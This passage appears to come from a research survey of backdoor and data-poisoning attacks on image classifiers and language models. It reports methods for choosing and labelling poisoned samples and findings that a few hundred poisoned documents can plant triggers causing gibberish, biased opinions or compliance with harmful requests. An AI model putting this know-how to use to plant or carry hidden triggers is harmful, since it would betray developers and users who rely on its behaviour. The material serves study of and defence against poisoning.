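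Das and colleagues did this for opinions about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden, using GPT-5-nano to rate how negative each answer was from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor averaged 0.13, and attacks based on particular tokens averaged 0.17 to 0.22. Of the three topic-based attacks, the strongest averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers wrote the training answers, while one of the others averaged 0.21 and the other 0.26 to 0.29. But the strongest attack used training answers from GPT-4, and the others used answers from the weaker model under attack, so better training answers may explain much of the apparent advantage of topics. An average score also isn't an ASR, since 0.48 could mean mild criticism in every answer or severe criticism in half of them.

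*BackdoorLLM* (2024) is a benchmark for backdoors in language models that covers poisoned data, altered weights and other methods. According to Liu and colleagues, it did not measure how noticeable the triggers were. *ELBA-Bench* added measures of the false trigger rate and of changes in perplexity and similarity, and reported more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks. In these experiments, single-word triggers had the most stable perplexity and similarity, unlike the rare words in short film reviews.

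Liu and colleagues also conclude that longer triggers work better when the model writes free text. On harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, a long trigger had an ASR of 87%, compared with 44% for a single word. The gap was much smaller on Mistral-7B, where the figures were 93% and 90.5%. The attacks also differed in ways other than trigger length.

### Whether reasoning stops a backdoor

A model that checks its answers against logical rules might reject an output that makes no sense. Corallo and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with a fixed logical program. In one task, the network recognises a handwritten digit z, and the program adds a separately supplied number c to it. The comparison model used the same image network but learned the final step from data.

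The four tasks were addition, multiplication, choosing compatible clothes and deciding how a car should act. The attacker could change images and final labels in the training data, but not c or the program. Corallo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and ran each experiment five times. They tested patches, warps, changes to image frequencies and artificial reflections, each in all-to-one and all-to-all versions.

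They predicted the highest possible ASR from a target's reachability:

R(yₜ) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = yₜ],

where K is the program and the probability is taken over the values of c in the test. To get 24 by multiplication, for instance, a trigger could make every digit look like a 6. This works only when c is 4, or about one time in ten. The bound assumes that the trigger makes the network see the same thing in every image. The table shows the results for the patch.

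| Task and target | Reachability | ASR, learned final step | ASR, logical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 10.5% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Clothing, bag | 81.2% | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing, T-shirt | 60.5% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
| Driving, stop | 100% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Driving, forward and stop together | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

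The program blocked impossible answers, such as a product of 13 from two single digits, but gave little protection against wrong answers that were possible. When the attacker only needed a wrong sum, the patch still succeeded 92.6% of the time. The image network had also learned the trigger. Its internal representations of triggered images formed a separate group even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

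These experiments used only images, so they are indirect evidence about text triggers that depend on meaning. They suggest that the target matters more than how the attacker expresses the trigger. A biased description of a company breaks no logical rule, whether the trigger is a rare word or the company itself. Rules might block an action that an agent is never permitted to take, but not one that is sometimes legitimate. The program's protection also relied on a value of c that the attacker couldn't change, but when the trigger is a topic or a date, the context itself may activate the backdoor.

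A language model's own step-by-step reasoning has no fixed program to enforce such rules. Liu and colleagues tested an attack that adds poisoned worked examples to the prompt without changing the model, and concluded that models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 included the attacker's reasoning step in 79.4% of its answers, compared with 48.1% for the weaker Vicuna-7B. But on common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 included it in 12.3% of answers and Vicuna-13B in 60.7%, even though GPT-3.5 was more accurate without the attack.

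## Which samples are poisoned and how they are labelled

After choosing a trigger function, the attacker must choose which training examples to put the trigger on and how to label them. The attacker may also add triggered examples with correct labels, which teach the network when not to produce the target. In the running example, the 500 poisoned images could be ships labelled "aeroplane" or aeroplanes labelled "aeroplane", and the attacker could add cats with the square that are still labelled "cat".

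### Dirty and clean labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and changes their labels to the target. Anyone who looks at a poisoned ship can see that the label "aeroplane" is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class, whose labels are already correct. Guo and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attacker or the legitimate trainer labels the poisoned images. With either method, the square should make the network classify a ship as an aeroplane at test time.

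Clean-label poisoning limits how many images the attacker can use. If the target class is aeroplanes, which make up 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the poisoning rate can't exceed 10%. In CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the limit is 1%. Researchers therefore often report the share of the target class that they poisoned, which Guo and colleagues call the class poisoning ratio. Poisoning 500 of the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes gives a class poisoning ratio of 10% but a poisoning rate of 1%.

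Correct labels usually make an attack weaker. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put a checkerboard patch on 500 randomly chosen, correctly labelled aeroplane images and got an attack success rate (ASR) of 45%. The dirty-label patch of Zhu and colleagues reached 89% with 432 images. The networks and training schedules also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

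### Why a correctly labelled image teaches little

Classifiers are usually trained with the loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. Each training step raises the network's score for the label in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a partly trained network gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.98 for an image of an aeroplane with the square. Then 1 − p is 0.02, and the network learns almost nothing from the image. For an image of a ship with the square, labelled "aeroplane", p might be 0.01. Then 1 − p is 0.99, and the effect on the score is about 50 times stronger. Only the square in this image supports the label, so the network learns to rely on it.

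Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of features. A randomly chosen image of an aeroplane has wings and sky in common with the other aeroplane images, and the network can use these to get the label right. Clean-label poisoning still works to some extent, presumably because the square is a useful clue early in training, before the network recognises aeroplanes reliably.

Li, Sun and colleagues describe a further problem they call entanglement. A network tends to use every feature that helps, so it may learn to respond to the square together with the wings and sky. When the attacker puts the square on a ship at test time, the wings are missing and the response is weaker. This can also happen with dirty labels if all the poisoned images come from one class. In their tests, the ASR fell as the poisoned images came from fewer classes, even though the number of images stayed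 the same.

### Making images harder to learn

Before adding the trigger, an attacker can alter an image so that its original features are less useful for predicting its label. According to *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), Alexander Turner and others proposed this for clean-label attacks, using adversarial perturbations or a generative network to alter the images. A person would still correctly label an altered picture of an aeroplane, for example, but the network is more likely to learn to rely on the trigger.

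Li, Sun and colleagues do this with the image-and-text model CLIP. They compare an image with a short description of each class to get a probability for each of the C classes. They then look for faint noise δ that makes these probabilities as equal as possible:

δ = argmin ‖q(x + δ) − (1/C, …, 1/C)‖²,

where q gives CLIP's probabilities. The noise may change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. If it worked perfectly on CIFAR-10 and the victim's network responded as CLIP does, a poisoned aeroplane would have p = 0.1, and the push towards the label would rise from 0.02 to 0.9. They report that adding this step made existing triggers more effective for attackers with access to only part of the data. The method doesn't need a model trained on the victim's dataset, but it depends on CLIP and the victim's network using similar features.

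### Choosing images that are already hard

Instead of altering the images, the attacker can pick ones that are difficult for the network. Nguyen and colleagues measured the difficulty of each CIFAR-10 aeroplane as the distance between a network's output probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for "aeroplane" and 0 for everything else. They then trained an 18-layer network four times, each time adding a stripe trigger to 500 images, or 10% of the class. The four poisoned sets were harder to learn than 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the class, and the ASR rose with difficulty. They trained only one network per level, but a second test found the same order. It used a trigger optimised by another method, poisoned only 25 images and averaged three runs. The ASR was 13.1% with easy images, 56.2% with random ones and 89.7% with hard ones.

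Measuring difficulty this way requires a network trained on all the classes. Nguyen and colleagues consider a supplier who provides images of just one class, such as a plant species that grows only in the supplier's region. They use a public network to find the images that look least like the rest of their class. Each image's score is its average distance, in the network's features, from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class. This score had a correlation of 0.50 with the measure of difficulty used in the first experiment.

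The table compares choosing images at random with choosing the highest-scoring ones when the attacker poisons 10% of the target class, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 150 in a set of German traffic signs.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hard | Traffic signs, random | Traffic signs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 45.0% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Blend | 37.6% | 52.9% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
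| Stripes | 60.5% | 80.6% | 48.1% | 57.1% |

The gains on traffic signs are much smaller, perhaps because signs of one type look alike, so there may be few unusual ones to choose, and because the public network was trained on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also tried training a network to separate the target class from unrelated images and picking the images with the highest loss. They describe the improvements on traffic signs as consistent, but one version of this method did worse than random selection in several tests. With blends on a VGG-19 network, its ASR was 16.6%, compared with 24.9% for random selection.

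### Selection as an optimisation problem

For an attacker who can poison n images, the ideal choice is the set P that solves

maximise ASR(θ*(P)) subject to |P| = n,

where θ*(P) are the weights the victim gets by training on the poisoned data. Clean accuracy must also stay above some limit. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, wrote the problem in this form and claim to be the first to improve poisoning by choosing the samples. Nobody can solve it exactly. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 500 images from the 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images that are not aeroplanes, and testing each one means training a network.

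Xia and colleagues used forgetting events as a sign that a poisoned sample is useful. A forgetting event occurs when the network gives a poisoned sample the target label after one training epoch but not after the next. When they poisoned CIFAR-10 with dirty labels, 66% of the poisoned samples had no forgetting events. Removing the 40% with the fewest forgetting events barely changed the attack success rate, while removing even a small share at random lowered it.

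This suggests a simple method, which is to train once with a large number of poisoned samples and keep the ones the network forgets most. But with more poison the network learns the trigger so easily that it rarely forgets any sample, and the differences disappear. With a small pool, most of the available images never get a test. The filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS) therefore keeps the pool small and changes its contents:

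1. Choose 500 images at random and poison them.
2. Train a network from scratch for 60 epochs and count the forgetting events for each poisoned image.
3. Discard the 250 that the network forgot least and replace them with new random images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.

The published algorithm ends with a replacement, so half of the final set consists of images that the last round did not test. Li, Xia and colleagues later added schedules that reduce the replaced share to 10% by the end.

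Xia and colleagues report that FUS raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 5 percentage points, or reached the same ASR with 25 to 53% fewer poisoned images. They compared the best of three FUS runs with the best of 30 random selections, as both took the same computing time. This baseline is harder to beat than an average random selection, but only slightly. In another of their tests, the best of ten random selections was about one point above the average.

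### The min-max strategy

Zhu and colleagues select from the whole dataset at once. They give each image a number mᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 otherwise, and solve

min over θ, max over m of (1/N) · Σ [ (1 − mᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + mᵢ · ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), yₜ) ],

where yₜ is the target label and the number of poisoned images is fixed. The maximisation picks the images that make the loss as large as possible, and the minimisation trains a substitute network on them. The idea is that a network that has learned the backdoor from difficult samples will also apply it to easy ones.

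The maximisation is easy because each image contributes separately. Poisoning image i changes the total by

dᵢ = ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), yₜ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

so the attacker ranks the images by dᵢ and takes the highest. Suppose the network gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.05 for two ships with the square. Without the square, it gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.5 for the other. The values of dᵢ are 2.94 and 2.30, so the attacker takes the ship that the network recognises more confidently. The substitute network trains for one epoch between selections, and 15 rounds are enough. FUS needs ten rounds of 60 epochs, or 40 times as many.

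The table gives the average ASR over three runs on CIFAR-10. The substitute network was smaller than the victim's.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Random | FUS | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target | 27 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Patch, one target | 108 | 62.6% | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Patch, each class to the next | 108 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 36.6% |
| Blend, one target | 216 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 87.2% |
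| Blend, each class to the next | 216 | 37.3% | 29.5% | 60.1% |
| Stripes, clean-label | 216 | 18.7% | 28.5% | 51.3% |
| Encoder's sample-specific noise, one target | 216 | 20.3% | 16.8% | 22.9% |

Selection makes little difference when there is too little poison for any set of samples to work, as with 27 images. It helps most at intermediate amounts of poison. FUS did no better than random selection in several of these tests, a weaker result than Xia and colleagues reported. One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues changed how the poison enters the dataset. Xia and colleagues added poisoned copies to the clean data, so the same ship appeared twice in training, labelled as an aeroplane with the square and as a ship without it. Zhu and colleagues replaced the originals, which removes this direct comparison. They also used much less poison.

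Zhu and colleagues require the same share of images from every class except the target, and none from the target class. When target-class images were allowed, the ASR of the patch fell from 80.6% to 75.3% in one test, and when the shares could also differ, it fell to 71.5%. A triggered image from the target class keeps its correct label, which makes it a clean-label sample, so the first drop fits the argument that models learn little from such samples. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because some of the other results varied by about five points between runs.

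### What makes a dirty-label sample useful

The two methods select different kinds of samples. FUS keeps the samples that the network often forgets. Zhu and colleagues found that the network rarely forgot the samples their method chose, although these gave a higher ASR. They also found that their method tended to choose images that the network classified confidently before poisoning.

That preference follows partly from their formula. The second term of dᵢ appears because poisoning an image removes its clean version from the training set. If the attacker added poisoned copies instead, the clean losses would stay in the total whichever images were chosen, and only the loss on the triggered image would matter. So the disagreement may come partly from replacing images rather than adding copies. It may also come partly from the poisoning rate, since Zhu and colleagues counted forgetting events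 at about 0.3% and Xia and colleagues at 5%.

An image's class doesn't explain its usefulness either. When the target was "truck", FUS chose automobiles most often. Xia and colleagues then picked images at random in the same class proportions, and the average ASR was 95.8%, compared with 95.7% for an even mix.

Li, Xia and colleagues propose curvature as an explanation. They measure how much adding the trigger changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and find that FUS tends to choose images where this change is small. But the 500 images with the smallest change did worse than 500 random ones, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Picking 500 at random from the 5,000 with the smallest change corrected the problem. Their combined method applies this filter first and then needs only one round of FUS. At a poisoning rate of about 1% on CIFAR-10, it had an ASR of 92.3%,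 compared with 87.1% for random selection.

### Choosing samples and triggers together

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, adjust the choice of images to the trigger. They count how often a network forgets each target-class image and also which wrong classes it chooses. An image that the network mistakes for several different classes is more useful, they argue, than one that it always mistakes for the same class. If N_c(x) is the number of times the network mistakes image x for class c, the score is

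s(x) = Σ w_c · N_c(x), with w_c = 1 − log(1 + N_c) / Σ log(1 + N_j),

where N_c is the total for class c over all the images and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes j. Rare mistakes therefore count for more. Three other versions replace the logarithm with functions that grow faster and so give more weight to variety.

The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 500 correctly labelled aeroplanes. The third trigger reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

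| Selection rule | Patch | Blend | Fewer colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.2% |
| Highest loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 47.9% |
| Largest gradient | 52.6% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Most forgotten | 71.7% | 71.1% | 78.1% |
| Forgetting and variety, best version | 82.1% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

With the faint colour trigger, the attack fails without sample selection but usually works with it. The last row somewhat overstates the results because it takes the best of four versions for each trigger. Another version reached only 68.7% with the patch, below the result for forgetting events alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger triggers need more weight on variety. They tested this with blends of four sizes, but the best versions often differed by only a point or two.

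They also change the trigger's blend ratio from 0.2 in every colour channel to 0.2 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.3 for blue, because people are less sensitive to blue than to green. A further selection rule gives priority to images that already resemble the trigger, such as aeroplane images with a dark corner when the trigger is a black patch, so that a person is less likely to notice the trigger.

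In a separate test with 500 images, the patch had an ASR of 20.5% with random images. Better selection raised this to 70.0%, a recoloured patch to 38.7%, and both together to 86.2%. The combined gain was about the sum of the separate gains for the patch, and somewhat larger than the sum for blends (31 points compared with 24). Adding the rule for hiding the trigger lowered the ASR to 77.7% for the patch and 77.5% for the blend, because it excludes some of the images that work best.

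### Whether a selection transfers

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network needs to select samples that also work on other networks. Xia and colleagues chose images with one set of networks and training settings, then tested them on four architectures with different optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates. The chosen images beat random ones by 1 to 6 points in every CIFAR-10 test. Wu and colleagues also found that their method outperformed selection by forgetting events across four architectures. Nguyen and colleagues chose images with a convolutional network, and these raised the ASR of a patch from 11.3% to 47.2% on a vision transformer, which has a very different design. In a similar test on traffic signs with another transformer, the ASR rose only from 6.7% to 7.5%. Li, Xia and colleagues cite later work on the limits of FUS when the victim transforms the images differently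 during training.

Transfer between triggers is less certain. Li, Xia and colleagues tested FUS with different triggers and concluded that a sample's usefulness comes from its interaction with the trigger rather than from the image alone. But Nguyen and colleagues ranked the images without using the trigger, and the same ranking helped all three of their triggers on CIFAR-10. The labels may explain the difference, because in a clean-label attack an unusual aeroplane is hard to learn whatever the attacker adds to it, so part of its value should carry over to other triggers. The gain still depended on the trigger, from 15 points for the blend to 47 for the patch.

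### Triggered samples that keep their true labels

A source-specific attack needs samples that limit the backdoor. Suppose the square should turn only ships into aeroplanes. If the attacker adds it to 500 ships and labels them "aeroplane", the rule "a square means aeroplane" fits all the training data, and it is simpler than a rule that also depends on the ship. The network will probably apply it to cats as well. The attacker therefore adds the square to cats, dogs, trucks and other classes and leaves their labels alone. The backdoor part of the loss becomes

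Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), aeroplane) over the poisoned ships + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), y) over the triggered images of other classes.

A network that relies on the square alone now gets the second sum wrong, so it has to recognise the ship too.

Correctly labelled samples can also make the trigger more precise. In that case the attacker keeps the ship and changes the trigger.

| Training image | Label | What the network can learn from it |
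|---|---|---|
| Ship, white square in the right corner | aeroplane | The backdoor |
| Cat, white square in the right corner | cat | The backdoor applies only to ships |
| Ship, white square in the left corner | ship | The position matters |
| Ship, grey square in the right corner | ship | The colour matters |

*WaNet*'s disturbed warps, *Input-Aware*'s borrowed patterns and *A4O*'s single alterations all serve the purpose described in the last two rows. The evidence that they are necessary is strongest for *Input-Aware*, because its triggers were almost interchangeable when the borrowed patterns were left out.

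The victim's training can make these samples ineffective if it mirrors images at random, as is common, because mirroring moves a square from the right corner to the left. The network would then see ships with a square on the left under both labels and could not learn that the position matters.

These extra samples contain the trigger but have correct labels, so checking labels won't reveal them. Adding 500 of them to 500 poisoned ships doubles the share of the training set that the attacker has to alter from 1% to 2%, though only 1% has false labels. A paper that reports only the mislabelled images therefore understates how many images the attacker has to alter.

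### Comparing one poisoning rule with another

To test a selection rule, researchers change which images carry the trigger and keep the trigger, the number of poisoned images and the training the same. They need several runs for each rule because results can vary widely between runs. With 216 randomly selected images and a patch that shifts every class to the next, the standard deviation over Zhu and colleagues' three runs was 14 points, larger than many of the gains these papers report. The random baseline can also change between experiments in the same paper. Wu and colleagues list an ASR of 37.2% for the patch on 500 random images in one comparison and 20.5% in another, so a gain is meaningful only against the baseline from the same experiment.

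Comparing labelling rules is harder because each rule needs different images. If the target class is aeroplane, a dirty-label attack poisons images from other classes, such as ships and cats, while a clean-label attack poisons images of aeroplanes. Researchers can still use the same trigger, number of poisoned images and training protocol for both attacks, and can choose the images at random so that selection doesn't favour either.

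Researchers can test the effect of correctly labelled triggered samples by training one network with them and one without, keeping the mislabelled images the same. In the source-specific example, they calculate the ASR on the 1,000 test images of ships. They also add the square to the 8,000 test images that show neither ships nor aeroplanes, and calculate the share that the network classifies as aeroplanes. If both rates are high, the network has learned an ordinary all-to-one backdoor. Researchers can test the precision of a trigger in the same way, using images of ships with the square in the wrong place or colour.

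## How many poisoned samples are needed

Suppose an attacker needs 500 poisoned images to backdoor a network trained on CIFAR-10. For a dataset ten times as large, the attacker needs 5,000 if success depends on the poisoning rate, but only 500 if it depends on the poison count. The difference matters most for language models, because some are trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens, far more than most attackers could place.

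### Why small image datasets can't separate rate from count

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so doubling the number of poisoned images also doubles the poisoning rate. An experiment that varies only the number of poisoned images therefore can't show whether the attack's success depends on that number or on the rate. Comparing different datasets doesn't help much, because the images, the classes and often the network also change. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the poisoned images fixed and vary the amount of clean data.

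In a single pass over the training data, a fixed number of poisoned samples pushes the network towards the backdoor about as much in a large dataset as in a small one. The poisoning rate sets the weight of the backdoor term in the training loss, so a larger dataset lowers that weight, but it also means more training steps. With N samples in batches of B, one pass takes N/B steps. If m samples are poisoned, they contribute on average m/N of each step, so their total contribution over the pass is m/B, which doesn't depend on N. The clean data can still matter if they weaken the backdoor between poisoned samples or make it harder to learn.

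### The same poison in twenty times as much data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

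The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the model produces gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can only be measured once the model has learned to refuse them. They had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

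The table shows the main runs. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The training token counts are calculated at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | failed | worked | worked |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | failed | worked | worked |
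| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | failed | worked | worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | failed | worked | worked |

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, well above the threshold. If success had depended on the poisoning rate, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

The experiment tested only three counts, so 250 poisoned documents were enough, but the minimum may be lower. It could be 110 for one model and 240 for another, and the table would look the same. Results during training give finer evidence, because the backdoor appeared after models of different sizes had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents. These numbers were most similar in the runs with 500.

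The main runs also don't show why the number of poisoned samples needed stayed so steady, because model size and clean data grew together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could compensate for the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data separate the two effects. The extra text made little difference in those runs, but they cover only a fourfold range of data. The explanation matters little to an attacker as long as developers keep increasing both model size and training data.

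Gibberish is a simple target, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more poisoned samples. They also don't claim to have shown an attack that survives realistic post-training.

### Switching language, and poison in concentrated batches

To test a less destructive behaviour, the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from a checkpoint halfway through and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar ASRs, even though those with lower poisoning rates had been trained on more clean text.

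The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on how they were distributed across batches. The model needed more when they made up 50% of a batch than when they made up 10%. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Each batch produces only one step, however many poisoned samples it contains.

Another test gives stronger evidence that the amount of clean data makes little difference. Three Pythia checkpoints, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining to almost the end, were trained on batches that contained only poisoned samples. All three reached a high ASR after four batches, although the latest had seen four times as much clean text as the earliest. With 1,024 samples in a batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned samples, or about 16 times the 250 documents used in the main experiment. The behaviour and the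 learning rate also differed between the experiments, so how the poison was distributed may not explain the whole gap. The number of poisoned samples needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given behaviour and way of training, and the figure of 250 is not universal.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and took the median of five runs for each setting. At a given poison count, the ASR hardly changed as the clean data grew. A program that searches for simple equations fitted the results with

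ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m),

where n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned samples. By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A constant rate would have required 3,000 in the larger one. As Souly and colleagues acknowledge, many other equations would fit the same data, so the formula is a summary of this range rather than a law to extrapolate from.

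In these runs, the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned samples, and only the harmless examples increased. The experiment didn't test a dataset with thousands of refusals, which a real safety dataset might contain and which are more likely than harmless examples to interfere with the backdoor. A similar experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo partly addresses this. Its backdoor switched the answer to German, and its clean examples were all ordinary questions with English answers, so every clean example trained the model to answer in English without the trigger. The ASR still passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, though several of the largest runs had only one seed.

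The learning rate affected the number of poisoned samples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for an ASR of 80% from 20 to 90. This fits the calculation for a single pass, in which each poisoned sample contributes to one weight update and the learning rate sets the size of that update.

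The order of the data mattered too. With Llama and a constant learning rate, 100 poisoned samples at the end of training worked about as well as 100 spread throughout, but 20 at the end were not enough. When the learning rate fell during training, poisoned samples at the end had little effect. An attacker who supplies only data usually can't choose the order, but random mixing is common and was also the most effective arrangement.

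### A backdoor that teaches only agreement

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models with poisoned examples that contain no harmful answers. Each example is a harmful request with a trigger word, followed by the single word "Sure". They tested whether a model that learns to agree in this way will go on to give harmful answers.

The experiments fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which between 5 and 250 were poisoned. For every poisoned example, the dataset also included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Each model was then tested on 100 new harmful requests that it had refused before fine-tuning, and the results are the median of three runs.

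The share of triggered requests that the models answered with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The share that received a harmful answer levelled off at only 60 to 80%, with about 50 examples. Neither dataset size nor model size changed this pattern much. The result supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, although the datasets varied only tenfold in size and the number of refusals again matched the number of poisoned examples.

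GPT-3.5-turbo also began to agree almost every time at about 50 examples, but it then stopped without giving a harmful answer, even with 400 examples. About 50 examples are therefore enough to backdoor this model only if success is defined as agreement.

When Tan and colleagues also removed all harmful requests from the fine-tuning data, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples before they agreed almost every time. The smaller Llama model gave a harmful answer to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it. The number of examples needed therefore also depends on how closely the poisoned requests resemble those the attacker will use later.

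### What high poisoning rates reveal

Some recent image experiments still use poisoning rates far above the likely minimum. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used 8,000 training images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They put a white three-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. They trained three simple classifiers: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

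The attack success rate (ASR) was between 96.67% and 100% in all 18 combinations. The lowest figure came from logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST with 5% of the images poisoned. For the same classifier, the ASR was 98.83% at 10% and 98.67% at 20%.

A rate of 5% is 400 images here. The attack already worked almost perfectly with 400, so the minimum is no higher than that, but it could be 300 or 10. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed throughout, so we can't tell from their figures how much the ASR would vary if they repeated the training. The difference between 98.83% and 98.67% is three test images, which is too small to interpret.

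### Spare capacity as a condition for a backdoor

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied mathematically when poisoning can plant a backdoor. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, illustrates their idea. If one corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every clean image, its weight has no effect on those images, so training can give it any value without losing accuracy on them. If the poisoned images have a white corner pixel and the target label, a large weight on that pixel fits both the clean and the poisoned data. The background of MNIST images is black, which is probably why even linear models learned Khan and Abusaqer's white square so easily.

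Manoj and Blum call this kind of freedom memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a class of models can give any combination of labels while remaining correct on ordinary data. A linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s if the data vary in only s of d dimensions, but its capacity can be zero if ordinary data fill the whole input space.

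They prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and that no attack can meet their definition of success if it is zero. When an attack exists, this many poisoned samples are enough:

m = C · (V + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and C is an unspecified constant. V is the VC dimension, a measure of a model class's flexibility, defined as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

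The formula doesn't include the amount of clean data, so for a fixed class of models, the theory predicts that a constant number of poisoned samples is enough however much clean data the trainer adds. The predicted number generally rises with model size, because V does. Souly and colleagues found no such rise in the number needed, but this is consistent with the theory, since the formula gives a number that is always enough and may be far above the minimum. A two-class linear classifier with 784 input pixels, the size of an MNIST image, has a VC dimension of 785. For an ASR of 95% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,760 samples if C is 1, nearly twice the size of Khan and Abusaqer's entire training set.

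The proofs assume that there are two labels, that some model in the class makes no errors on clean data, and that training finds a model with the fewest possible errors on the training set. The last assumption makes the poisoning rate irrelevant. Such a learner has to fit the poison even if it is one sample in a billion, because any other solution has more training errors. Real training often stops earlier or discourages large weights, so it may leave a few rare samples unlearned. For example, Schneider and colleagues' independent triggers began to work only after about 70 epochs.

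### How readily a model learns a backdoor

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how the flexibility of a model affects backdoor learning. They train a classifier on the loss

L(clean data) + β · L(poisoned data) + λ · Ω(w),

where Ω(w) is a penalty that grows with the weights and λ sets its strength, a technique known as regularisation. They raise β from 0, which ignores the poison, to 1, which gives it full weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β. A curve that drops steeply near β = 0 means that the model learns the backdoor even when the poison counts for little. They rescale the slope at that point to a score between −1 and 1, where a score near 1 means fast learning.

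Most of the tests used simple classifiers on pairs of classes, with 1,500 training images and poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. The classifiers learned the backdoor faster with more poisoned samples, a larger or more visible trigger, or weaker regularisation. In some settings, the model classified clean images accurately but the backdoor mostly failed, because the model was flexible enough to learn the main task but not the backdoor as well. This happened in fewer settings when the trigger was stronger.

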